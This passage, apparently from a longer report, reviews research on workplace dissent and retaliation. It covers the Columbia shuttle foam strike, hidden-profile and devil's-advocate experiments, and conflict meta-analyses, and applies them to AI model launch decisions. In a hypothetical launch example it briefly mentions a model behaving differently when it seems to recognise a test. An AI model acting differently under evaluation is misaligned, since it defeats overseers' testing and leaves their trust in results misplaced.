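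That result might only mean that poor performers complain more. To address this, the second study gave 45 MBA students and working professionals written material in which an employee either challenged or supported a policy. Acting as managers, they rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department. Again, team members who challenged tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

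The participants in the last two studies had no real careers at stake, and many had probably never managed anyone. Still, the three studies agree, and they suggest that a dissenter can lose out even if no one decides to retaliate. A manager who sincerely believes that the tester has become a weaker employee will record a lower rating. A policy against retaliation is unlikely to catch this, because the manager would truthfully deny having punished anyone.

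Insecurity may explain some of the hostility. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel studied managers who doubted they could meet the expectations of their role. In their field study, these managers asked for input less often than others did, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less competent in a managerial role. Defensiveness made these participants less willing to ask for input, harsher in judging an employee who spoke up, and less inclined to use the employee's suggestion.

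The experiment rules out the possibility that unreceptive managers merely lose confidence when nobody talks to them. It also suggests a problem for companies that grow fast. Many AI developers have promoted excellent researchers to run teams within a few years, and an expert on neural networks may feel like a beginner at managing people.

### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of how common retaliation is vary widely. The Ethics Resource Center, a US nonprofit that is now part of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, found in 2013 that 21 percent of employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. In the Initiative's survey for 2020, the figure for US employees was 79 percent. Much of the increase may come from differences in who answered and how they understood the questions, since actual retaliation probably did not almost quadruple in seven years.

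The Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects US civil servants, surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals.

In a 1986 study of federal employees, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli found that whistleblowers reported more retaliation when they lacked support from their managers, when the wrongdoing was serious, and when they had gone outside the organisation. The last link may arise partly because employees whose managers have begun to punish them have more reason to go outside. If the link with seriousness holds at AI developers, the employees with the most important warnings may face the most retaliation.

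These rates are all self-reported and can be too high or too low. Some employees may blame their objection for a setback that had another cause. Others may never learn that a manager spoke against them in private. A survey of current staff also misses anyone the company has forced out.

A bigger problem is that only people who speak up can suffer retaliation for it. Suppose 100 employees notice a problem, and their managers would punish 30 of them for raising it. If 25 of those 30 expect this and keep quiet, and the other 75 employees speak up, a perfectly accurate survey would show a retaliation rate of 7 percent (5 out of 75). The better employees are at predicting which managers would punish them, the lower the measured rate will be.

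Company records can partly show how managers respond to dissent. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, Burris, Detert and Romney examined how speaking up related to performance ratings and involuntary turnover, both of which managers control. They also compared employees' and managers' views of how much each employee spoke up, since the two may differ. But dismissal records don't contain the true motive, and an employer may have legitimate reasons to dismiss a dissenter, as OpenAI said it had when it fired three people in October 2026.

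### When a manager is right to say no

A launch manager may find much of this unfair. If 20 people object to some part of a launch and two are right, a manager who gave in to everyone would make 18 bad changes to get two good ones. A manager who rejected 90 percent of the objections might have judged every one correctly. An observer can therefore learn little about a company's receptiveness from the share of objections it accepts without knowing how many deserved to succeed.

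A manager may also know things that the tester does not. Another team may already have run the missing test, or the security staff may have found a weakness that they cannot safely describe to everyone. Confidentiality can justify withholding such details, but it is a weaker excuse for not answering at all, because the manager can say that a confidential reason exists and let someone with the right access check it for the tester.

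A tester who raises a concern can reasonably expect an answer that addresses it. "We have considered your feedback" could answer any complaint. "We ran those tests last month on a nearly identical model, and we will delay if this one scores differently" is also a refusal, but it shows that someone understood the objection and specifies what evidence would change the decision. A tester who thinks the two models are less alike than the manager does can then dispute that point.

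### Consultation for show

Managers sometimes ask for views with no intention of using them, which researchers call "pseudo voice". They can have good reasons to do this. Company policy may require them to consult, and people who get a chance to speak tend to feel more fairly treated and accept decisions more readily. As long as nobody notices, managers can get those benefits without considering what anyone said.

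*Companies look better when workers have a say* (2021) reports that companies also looked better to outsiders when they publicly disclosed programmes that let staff take part in strategic decisions, although the staff's input seldom shaped those decisions. The study it describes, led by James Westphal, a business professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed chief executives and top managers at 181 companies that had disclosed such programmes.

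A company can also sign a formal agreement and still leave the complaint unresolved. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) describes research from HEC Paris, a business school, on puppeteers at Disney's theme parks in California. The puppeteers started a union effort after Disney switched to cheaper, less comfortable puppets. Disney eventually agreed to a labour contract, then phased out the puppet shows, a response the researchers call "voice veneer". Disney may have had commercial reasons for ending the shows. An observer who saw only the signed contract would have counted it as a success for the puppeteers.

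Employees who realize that their manager asks for input but disregards it become harder to consult. Stumpf (2023) notes that people tend to keep speaking up if managers responded well to their earlier input. In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare institution, those who felt they had a say generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded what they said. Employees were surveyed only once, so the study could not track whether they grew disillusioned over time. The results suggest that asking for input has much less benefit when managers disregard it, a weaker finding than the common claim that employees then speak up less than if they had never been asked.

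The same researchers put the questions about disregard to 14 managers, who admitted to slightly more of it than their employees had noticed. If employees can overestimate how well their managers listen, investors and regulators are unlikely to judge this better by reading a policy. In their restaurant study, Detert and Burris similarly distinguished managers who profess openness from those whose behaviour welcomes concerns. An open-door policy shows that a company wants people to think it listens, but to find out whether it does, an observer would have to ask who used the policy, what they said, and what the company did about it.

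### The foam strike on *Columbia*

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, *Columbia* broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used emails, logs and interviews to reconstruct how managers had dealt with engineers' concerns during the flight.

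Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had captured the damage clearly. They wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. Three separate requests went to managers:

- On 17 January, Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film, asked Wayne Hale, a manager in the shuttle programme.
- On 21 January, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, a senior shuttle engineer at NASA, because White's employees were worried.
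- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed an engineering manager, Paul Shack, and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, and the military began looking for ways to take the pictures. On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and Ham stopped the work. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers who were assessing the damage, and later said publicly that she had not known they wanted images. The Board criticised managers for asking who wanted the photographs instead of whether the request had merit.

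The engineers then mistook the refusal for a final answer to Rocha, although it was partly a response to the request that had begun with Page. They also heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", but when the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to prove that the damage was bad before they could get the photographs they needed to assess it. The Board pointed out that this reversed the usual rule, under which engineers must show that a flight is safe.

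Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and mentioning the NASA posters that urged staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. When a colleague in mission operations offered the next day to pursue the images another way, Rocha declined because he believed managers would not change their minds without definitive data. Other engineers told the Board they had feared ridicule from peers and managers. Nothing in the Board's account of the flight suggests that anyone was about to lose a job over the foam.

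The managers had reasons not to be concerned. Shuttles hit by foam on earlier flights had all landed. An engineer they trusted as an expert on the heat-resistant tiles told them any damage would be a maintenance issue after landing. Turning *Columbia* for the photographs would also have interrupted experiments. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it."

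The engineers made serious mistakes too. They estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage from small debris. On 24 January they reported great uncertainty but no threat to the flight, and two days later Rocha accepted the analysis. By then, if a manager had asked the engineers directly whether *Columbia* was safe to land, they would probably have said yes. The photographs might have shown both the engineers and the managers that they were wrong.

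Ham did ask at least one good question. About an hour after the cancellation, she emailed Austin and another manager to ask whether they could say that lost foam was never dense enough to endanger a shuttle. Austin replied that afternoon with a capitalised "NO" and explained that foam damage could cause part of the structure to fail on re-entry. The Board credited the managers with recognising the danger, but found that they did little in response. At their meeting on 24 January, they heard a spoken summary of the damage assessment and asked no technical questions, and the official minutes left out the foam.

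It is uncertain whether photographs would have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle, *Atlantis*, could have rescued them, and judged a rescue challenging but feasible. NASA would have had to establish before 22 January that the damage was potentially catastrophic, and then prepare and launch *Atlantis* without problems. Managers might have had time if they had acted at once on Page's request, but it was almost certainly too late for that plan when Rocha sent his email on the afternoon of 21 January.

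After the accident, managers said that engineers with a safety concern had been obliged to report it. The Board replied that leaders had a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation to create ways for engineers to be heard. The Board knew about the disaster when it wrote its report, and nobody commissions a similar report when managers dismiss a concern and the shuttle lands safely. The case therefore cannot show how often dismissing concerns leads to an accident, but it shows in unusual detail how a concern can reach several managers and still go unresolved.

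The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought less of NASA's safety culture than NASA did, writing in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the agency's briefings about it "did not reflect reality." Safety representatives attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings throughout Columbia's final flight, but the Board found them too passive to relay anyone's doubts.

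## Whether dissent improves decisions

During *Columbia*'s last flight, managers and engineers each knew things the other group did not. Psychologists have recreated this kind of situation in the laboratory by giving each member of a group some facts the others lack. Their experiments are the best evidence that silencing dissent makes decisions worse. Surveys of real teams seem to contradict this, because teams that report more disagreement tend to perform slightly worse.

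### How a group can miss what its members know

Suppose a tester, a security engineer and a policy specialist at an AI developer have to decide together whether to launch a model on Monday or wait a month. They all know the same three reasons to launch: customers are asking for the model, it beats its main rival on standard tests, and the previous model caused no trouble.

Each of them also knows two reasons to wait that the others haven't heard. The tester has seen the model behave differently when it seemed to recognise a test, and knows that people have tested the model only in English. The security engineer knows about an unfixed weakness in the servers and a recent attempt to break in. The policy specialist knows that two outside experts have asked for more time, and that the staff who handle emergencies will be away next week.

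If every reason counts equally, the evidence adds up as follows.

| | Reasons to launch | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three | 3 | 0 |
| Known only to the tester | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the security engineer | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the policy specialist | 0 | 2 |
| What each person sees before the meeting | 3 | 2 |
| What the group knows altogether | 3 | 6 |

All three arrive at the meeting in favour of launching, although together they know twice as many reasons to wait as to launch. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Nobody in the example is afraid to speak, but if they voted quickly, they would still unanimously make the wrong decision.

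Discussion may not help much, because a fact that all three people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one knows. Suppose each person has a 50 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. Each reason to launch, which all three know, then comes up 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³), and each reason to wait, which only one knows, comes up 50 percent of the time. On average the group hears 2.6 reasons to launch and 3 to wait. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think, so the group could easily hear more reasons to launch than to wait.

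In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information. Only 18 percent did when the experimenters divided the information so that members had to pool it to see which option was best, an arrangement called a hidden profile. Several later experiments also found that groups chose worse when information was divided this way.

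### Disagreement in the laboratory

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement improves group decisions. They asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, in which the best candidate had three good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and two bad.

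The students studied their information and privately named a favourite. The experimenters then formed some groups whose members agreed on a favourite and others whose members disagreed, and told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best. In other groups, every member had all the information from the start. The analysis covered 135 groups.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose correctly |
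|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the right candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the right candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Dissent therefore helped even when every member began with a wrong answer, though about three-quarters of those groups still chose badly. It helped far more when one of the dissenters was right. The amount of disagreement didn't matter. Groups split two against one did about as well as groups in which all three members wanted different people.

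Video recordings suggest why even mistaken dissent was useful. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54 percent. The groups that disagreed also repeated facts more evenly, instead of returning mainly to what everybody knew or what suited their own favourite. While arguing about the wrong candidates, they mentioned more facts about the right one. In one group that agreed from the start, members named their favourite and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

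In the launch example, the tester might object over a worry about chemical weapons that turns out to be unfounded. If the argument leads the security engineer to mention the weakness in the servers, the objection has still improved the decision. A manager who judges objections only by whether they prove correct will miss this benefit.

The result for mistaken dissent is statistically fragile, however. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen correctly, the difference between 7 and 26 percent would not have been significant by the usual standard. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement. In their experiment, 12 percent of the groups meant to disagree succeeded, compared with 24 percent of those meant to agree. A flaw in the experiment may explain this result. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern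 of opinions.

The evidence for correct dissent is statistically much stronger, but the experimenters could not randomly assign students to prefer the right candidate. Students who preferred that candidate despite having incomplete information may have been better judges or more persuasive than the others, which would explain some of their groups' success.

The experiment also did not test what happens when a dissenter is silenced. Applying its results to that case requires assuming that a group with a silent dissenter does about as badly as a group that agrees. On that assumption, silencing a dissenter who is right would cut the chance of a correct decision from 62 percent to about 7 percent. The true drop is probably smaller, since people who hide their opinion may still mention some of the facts behind it.

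The experiment also gave dissenters an unusual advantage. Each group had to decide unanimously, so two students who agreed could not outvote the third. A launch manager can usually overrule a tester, and so has less need to work through the tester's reasons. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, similarly argue that minority dissent leads to innovation only in teams whose members take a large part in decisions. Inviting the tester to email a comment may therefore achieve much less than giving the tester a say in the launch.

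### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

A company that finds too little dissent among its staff can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its plans. An AI developer, for example, could tell an internal team to argue against releasing a model.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. In an experiment that Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two other people also favoured a low award. In some conditions, another person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had programmed the arguments in advance, and the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical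 ones.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for what they already believed. The same arguments prompted more open-minded thinking when participants believed the other person meant them.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people came up with. They also varied what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and others did not know. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate. Picking a real doubter to play the part may not be enough, since the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

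In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent might be persuaded or might persuade you, but a devil's advocate will keep objecting however good your answer is, so you have less reason to think hard about it.

Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding from this research that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't work. Charles Schwenk reviewed research on the technique in 1990 and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who heard no opposition. Both findings can be true, because an assigned opponent can be worse than a sincere one and still be better than none.

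Devil's advocacy may be most useful for exposing weak assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

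Nemeth's experiments have their own weakness as evidence about decisions, because they measured thoughts and solutions rather than decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that reading someone's opinion by oneself is different from discussing it in a group, and that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. No experiment described here tested whether groups with sincere dissenters reach the right answer more often than groups with assigned dissenters on something as complicated as a product launch.

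At an AI developer, the value of a team assigned to oppose a launch depends largely on whether it tests the model or only argues. If it breaks through the model's safeguards, it has found a real weakness, whether or not its members actually oppose the launch. If it only argues, managers can discount its objections as part of the job. They may even become more confident, having heard the case against the launch and answered it to their own satisfaction.

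Still, an assigned role lets a tester who is afraid of being labelled difficult raise a sincere concern while officially just doing what the manager asked. It also makes it harder for the manager to tell that the tester means it. A company could get some of the benefits of both assigned and voluntary dissent by having an opposing team collect evidence and identify weak assumptions, then asking each member privately whether they would launch.

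### Why teams that argue more don't perform better

Researchers who study real teams usually distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. For years many of them believed that task conflict was good for teams and relationship conflict was bad, a view also found in many management textbooks.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) tested that view in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 30 studies. They found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse team performance, to almost exactly the same degree.

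A 2012 meta-analysis of 116 studies and 8,880 groups by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (also a chapter of de Wit's 2013 *The paradox of intragroup conflict*) found almost no average relationship between task conflict and performance. Relationship conflict was still associated with worse performance. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026), the newest and largest meta-analysis, combined 268 samples and found a small negative relationship between task conflict and performance.

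| Meta-analysis | Size | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| de Wit | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 |

The numbers are average correlations, adjusted for measurement error. The correlation of −0.09 for task conflict is slight. Roughly 47 percent of teams in the half with more task conflict would perform better than the typical team, compared with 53 percent in the other half. For relationship conflict, at −0.28, the figures would be about 41 and 59 percent.

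Results vary widely around these averages. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in most settings the true correlation between task conflict (disagreement about the work) and performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30, so in some kinds of team, more task conflict is associated with clearly better performance.

The most consistent finding is that disagreement about the work is less strongly associated with poor performance when it stays separate from personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −0.10 between task conflict and performance in studies where task and relationship conflict were weakly linked, compared with −0.35 where they were strongly linked. Two later meta-analyses found the same pattern. If an employee says a week of testing is too short and the launch manager hears "you are bad at your job", the two of them will probably spend the meeting defending themselves, and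 the company will learn little about the test schedule.

De Dreu and Weingart also cite research suggesting that disagreement does less harm in teams with trust, norms of openness and psychological safety. They suspect that a little conflict makes people think harder, while intense conflict takes up the attention they need for the task. But their own results don't show that task conflict helps on average when personal friction is low, since even the correlation of −0.10 was significantly below zero.

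Two other apparent exceptions are less certain. De Wit found a slightly positive correlation of 0.09 among top management teams, compared with −0.21 among teams lower down, but the larger meta-analysis found no reliable difference between the two levels. De Wit also found that task conflict was related more favourably to decision quality than to overall performance. Yuan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 with decision quality, but from only eight samples. The plausible range runs from −0.29 to 0.67, or from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

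There is little field evidence for or against the usual claim that dissent improves decisions. Most of the research measures overall team performance, which may depend on speed and coordination as well as on choosing correctly. For example, a team that reaches a better plan through debate can still score badly because it delivers late.

Poor performance may also cause conflict. A team that misses its targets has more to argue about and more reason to assign blame. This probably explains part of the negative correlation. In the data Yuan and colleagues analysed, the average correlation was about −0.17 in studies that measured conflict and performance at the same time, but only −0.03 in studies that measured performance later. The correlation was also more negative when team members rated their own performance, perhaps because people who have been arguing feel that things are going badly.

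These studies typically ask people how often their team disagrees about the work. A team whose members agree and a team whose members are too frightened to disagree could both report very little conflict. This is the most important limitation for the claim about silence, because it means the meta-analyses can't show that a manager who silences a dissenter will improve the team's performance. They do count against the idea that more disagreement is generally better, and against managers provoking arguments for their own sake.

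How people express disagreement may matter too. Yuan and colleagues found more favourable results when studies' questionnaires asked about debates and discussions than when they asked about conflicts and disagreements. The difference disappeared when they accounted for several other features of the studies at once, so it is only weak evidence. It fits the laboratory experiments, in which dissent helped by bringing out information.

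### How far this applies to an AI release

The students choosing a pilot knew a right answer existed. They could win a voucher for a music CD, but their careers were not at stake, and most finished within 45 minutes. The people deciding whether to release or train an AI model have much more to lose, and nobody can tell them afterwards which choice was best.

The experiments apply most directly when a dissenter knows a fact that the others don't. If the security engineer reveals an unrepaired weakness in the servers, colleagues can check it, just as the students could compare good and bad points once they pooled them. Hidden profiles are probably common at AI developers, which divide work among many specialists. A simple precaution would be to ask everyone at a launch meeting what they know before asking what they want, since an early show of hands can end the discussion before the important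 facts come up.

But employees may have reasons to hold those facts back. Toma and Butera note in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that group members often have competitive incentives when making decisions, whereas much of the classic research had them cooperate. A team leader whose promotion depends on the launch may not volunteer a disappointing test result. Dissent from someone else could prompt the leader to disclose it, or make the leader more guarded.

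Many disputes about AI would continue even if everyone shared all their information. Suppose an engineer and a launch manager see the same test results, but the engineer thinks a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of harm and the manager thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. A month's delay would cost $2 million and remove the danger. The engineer expects the delay to prevent $10 million of harm and the manager only $100,000, so the engineer would wait and the manager would launch. Discussion may reveal why they differ and perhaps suggest a test that would narrow the gap. But there may be no hidden fact that settles the matter, and hidden-profile experiments provide little evidence on how dissent affects decisions in such cases.

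Commercial pressure makes this harder, because the losses from waiting are usually much easier to see than the harm avoided. The sales staff can say roughly how much revenue a month's delay would lose, while the engineer can offer only a disputed probability of harm. Sincere dissent might lead the others to examine that probability more carefully, as it led Nemeth's participants to think more openly, but it might also turn into the kind of personal conflict associated with poor performance.

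The company won't quickly learn from experience who was right either. If the engineer's estimate is correct and the company launches ten such models, there is still about a 90 percent chance that none causes the harm (0.99¹⁰). If the manager's estimate is correct, that chance is 99.9 percent. Ten harmless launches would therefore be only slight evidence for the manager, but by then the engineer would probably struggle to get anyone to listen.

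## What silencing dissent costs and what hearing it costs

If the launch manager stops listening to the engineer, the company saves time at once. The harm comes later, and few people will trace it back to a conversation that never took place. If the manager does listen, the manager can see the lost afternoon but not the accident that listening may have prevented.

### A start-up whose leaders kept quiet

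In the best-known study of the consequences of silence, Leslie Perlow, who uses anthropological methods to study businesses, spent 19 months observing one company, Versity.com. Four University of Michigan undergraduates had started it in 1999 to publish free lecture notes online and earn money from advertisers. According to Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003), the founders raised $875,000 from relatives and private investors, hired professional managers, moved to California and saw the company's value reach $125 million. Another company then bought Versity, and three months later the business was bankrupt.

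The founders and managers continually hid disagreements from each other. Two founders, Howie and Clyde, clashed over an early employee's performance but hid their real concerns to protect their relationship. Peter, the chief executive they hired, never fully explained his worries about competitors or about the ethics of the core business, which many professors disliked. The founders increasingly distrusted Peter's motives for selling the company but never said so.

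The managers told Perlow many of their concerns while they were still withholding them from each other, which makes this evidence better in one way than interviews about past silences. But The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work* reports that Perlow noticed the pattern only towards the end, when looking back at what people had said behind one another's backs. Anyone who searches the records of a failing company for fateful silences will probably find some. Confiding in a sympathetic outsider may also have made it a little easier for the managers not to confront each other.

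Perlow and Nelson Repenning of MIT used the case in 2009 to explain how silence can feed on itself:

1. A deadline makes people feel that they have no time to work through a difference.
2. They keep it to themselves, and the group moves on.
3. The unresolved difference resurfaces as work that somebody has to redo. People who have swallowed their concerns also withdraw, putting less into the work and into each other.
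4. Rework and withdrawal leave less time before the next deadline, so the pressure to keep quiet grows.

A tester at an AI developer might say nothing about a weak safeguard so that a model can launch on time. Customers then bypass the safeguard, and engineers spend two weeks repairing it. This shortens the schedule for the next model by two weeks, so its testers have even less time to object.

Perlow observed the deadlines, the silences and the private complaints, but the links between them are an interpretation. In *The speed trap*, an earlier paper from a 19-month study of an internet start-up, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) drew causal loop diagrams, in which arrows run from each factor to whatever it increases or reduces. They concluded that a company's need for speed, which managers usually blame on the market, can result partly from its own past emphasis on speed.

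A diagram of this kind shows the direction of each effect but not its size, and the size determines whether silencing disagreement helps a team catch up or puts it further behind. Suppose a team that is ten hours behind catches up by skipping ten hours of argument, and does the same each time rework puts it behind again. If every hour skipped causes half an hour of rework, the team is soon five hours behind, then two and a half, and the delay keeps shrinking. If every hour skipped causes an hour and a half of rework, the team is 15 hours behind after one round and 76 hours behind after five. Nobody measured that ratio at Versity. It may also vary between disagreements, since skipping an argument about a logo rarely causes rework.

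One company's history is not enough to show whether silence does more harm than good. Other start-ups of the period may have kept just as quiet and prospered, or argued freely and gone bankrupt. Perlow thought it unlikely that silence alone destroyed Versity, which was also hit by the dotcom collapse. After later interviews in shops, charities and the military, Perlow became convinced that the same habit was widespread, but how common silence is gives little indication of how much harm it does.

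### Resignations, effort and burnout

Much better evidence exists on resignations, because two teams of economists decided at random which factory workers would get a say.

In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022), Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham studied 1,871 workers at a large clothing manufacturer in India, just after the workers received a pay rise about a third as large as they had expected. The economists invited roughly half of them to answer a confidential survey about their pay, supervisors and working conditions. The invited workers were 20 percent less likely than the others to quit in the following months, and they missed fewer days of work. The effects were largest among the most disappointed workers. About 18 percent of the whole sample left within five months, so the survey probably reduced departures from around 20 in every 100 workers to around 16.

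The firm did not have to fix anything to get this result. Before the survey, interviewers told workers that the firm wanted to know how satisfied they were, which may partly explain the result. This is encouraging for an employer that wants to keep its staff, but less so for safety, because an AI developer could retain more of its testers through a survey without changing its model or delaying the launch.

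The second experiment took place at a Chinese car factory with 76 production teams and about 1,250 workers. Cai and Wang (2020), in *Improving Management through Worker Evaluations*, had workers in half of the teams rate their manager anonymously every month on matters such as fairness and openness to suggestions. For the first six months, the ratings made up a fifth of the manager's performance score. Workers in these teams were 6.2 percentage points less likely to quit, which cut resignations by more than half, and their teams did 2.3 percent better on the company's performance measures. The teams improved because they lost fewer experienced people and had fewer beginners to train, not because individual workers became more productive.

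The ratings took each team less than ten minutes a month, which adds up to at most about 830 hours over eight months for some 625 factory workers. They prevented about 39 resignations, so preventing each one took less than 22 hours of workers' time.

Cai and Wang think the managers' behaviour explains the result better than the workers' pleasure at having a say. Workers reported that managers who received ratings encouraged them more and criticised them less. Results were better where managers clearly remembered the ratings, but whether workers remembered them made no difference. Managers weren't assigned at random to remember, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. J-PAL's *Worker Evaluations of Managers and Productivity in China* adds that the improvements lasted after the ratings stopped.

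Giving workers a say does not always reduce turnover. Adhvaryu and colleagues cite research from Finland, where putting workers' representatives on company boards did not change how many people left. Both factory experiments added a way to speak up where workers had few or none. Closing an existing channel might drive out more or fewer people than opening one retains. Neither experiment concerned dissent about a product, so a survey may not be enough to keep an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous.

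Resignations can be expensive. *Companies Can Lose Time Over Conflicts* (Dirrler and Podruzsik, 2022) cites estimates that replacing an employee costs between 25 and 240 percent of the annual salary. For a researcher who earns $500,000, that is between $125,000 and $1.2 million. Such a wide range suggests that the estimates count very different things.

Evidence about lost motivation, which is on Eilerman's list of hidden costs, is less direct. In a 2009 survey by Christine Porath and Christine Pearson, which Dirrler and Podruzsik also cite, 48 percent of respondents said they had reduced their effort after someone at work treated them rudely, and 38 percent said they had reduced the quality of their work. A manager can silence a tester without being rude, so these results may not apply to silenced dissent, and respondents may not have described their own reactions accurately.

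Burnout is a prolonged response to stress at work that includes exhaustion and cynicism. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found a correlation of 0.43 between silence and burnout. At that correlation, roughly 64 percent of the more silent half of employees would be more burned out than the typical employee, compared with 36 percent of the less silent half. Employees who spoke up more tended to be less burned out, but that correlation was weaker, at −0.28.

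Lainidi and colleagues infer that reducing silence would lower burnout more than increasing voice would. Their data cannot establish this, because they found only one study that followed people over time. Holding back a concern may be exhausting, as they suggest, but an exhausted employee may also lack the energy to argue with the boss. An overbearing manager could cause both the silence and the burnout.

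### What it takes to listen

The most obvious drawback of hearing dissent is the time it takes. Dirrler and Podruzsik asked 675 people in Germany to recall one conflict at work and estimate how long they had spent on it. On average, they reported between four and five hours each on taking part in the conflict, worrying about it and trying to solve it. They also reported losing about 63 hours to illness, but the researchers counted a day of illness as 24 hours. Counting eight working hours a day gives about 21 hours, much of it from a few people with very long absences.

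These figures don't separate quarrels people had from those they avoided. Employees can worry about a disagreement, or avoid a colleague, without raising the issue. A manager who silences an objection may therefore save hours of discussion but still lose staff time to worry.

Delaying a launch to review a concern can cost more than the review itself. If a month's delay costs a company $2 million, a week costs about $500,000, many times the salaries of the people reviewing a tester's concern. But a review delays a launch only if it finishes after everything else is ready. Two people can complete a 40-hour review in half a week, so a concern raised three weeks before the launch date may cause no delay, while the same concern raised the evening before could. Employees who wait until they are certain before speaking therefore make a costly delay more likely.

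Objections can also damage relations between colleagues. *Can Voice Harm Team Performance?* (Baker, 2018) examines other scholars' warnings that speaking up may harm a team, and considers personal conflict and trust as possible explanations. Personal conflict is associated with worse performance much more consistently than disagreement about the work is.

Most concerns will turn out to be unfounded or unimportant. Each false alarm takes up time, and some will persuade a manager to delay a safe launch. False alarms can also make reviewers less thorough. A reviewer who has examined 49 harmless concerns in a row may spend an hour on the fiftieth instead of a week, even though it may be serious.

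Listening to dissent can also increase the risk of leaks. A reviewer can't assess a weakness in a company's servers without knowing what it is, and everyone who knows might reveal it, carelessly or on purpose. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, telling four people creates a 0.4 percent risk of a leak, and telling 400 creates a 33 percent risk. Companies therefore have reason to choose reviewers carefully, but they still need some, because an attacker may find the weakness without any leak.

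### Whether there can be too much dissent

If silence and constant argument are both harmful, the best amount of dissent should lie between them. MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Podsakoff (2011) tested this idea in *Challenge-oriented organizational citizenship behaviors and organizational effectiveness*, a study of what employees do beyond their formal duties to question or change how a workplace runs. They found that groups performed better as members challenged more, up to a point, and then worse.

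A simple formula for such a curve is

performance = bV − cV²

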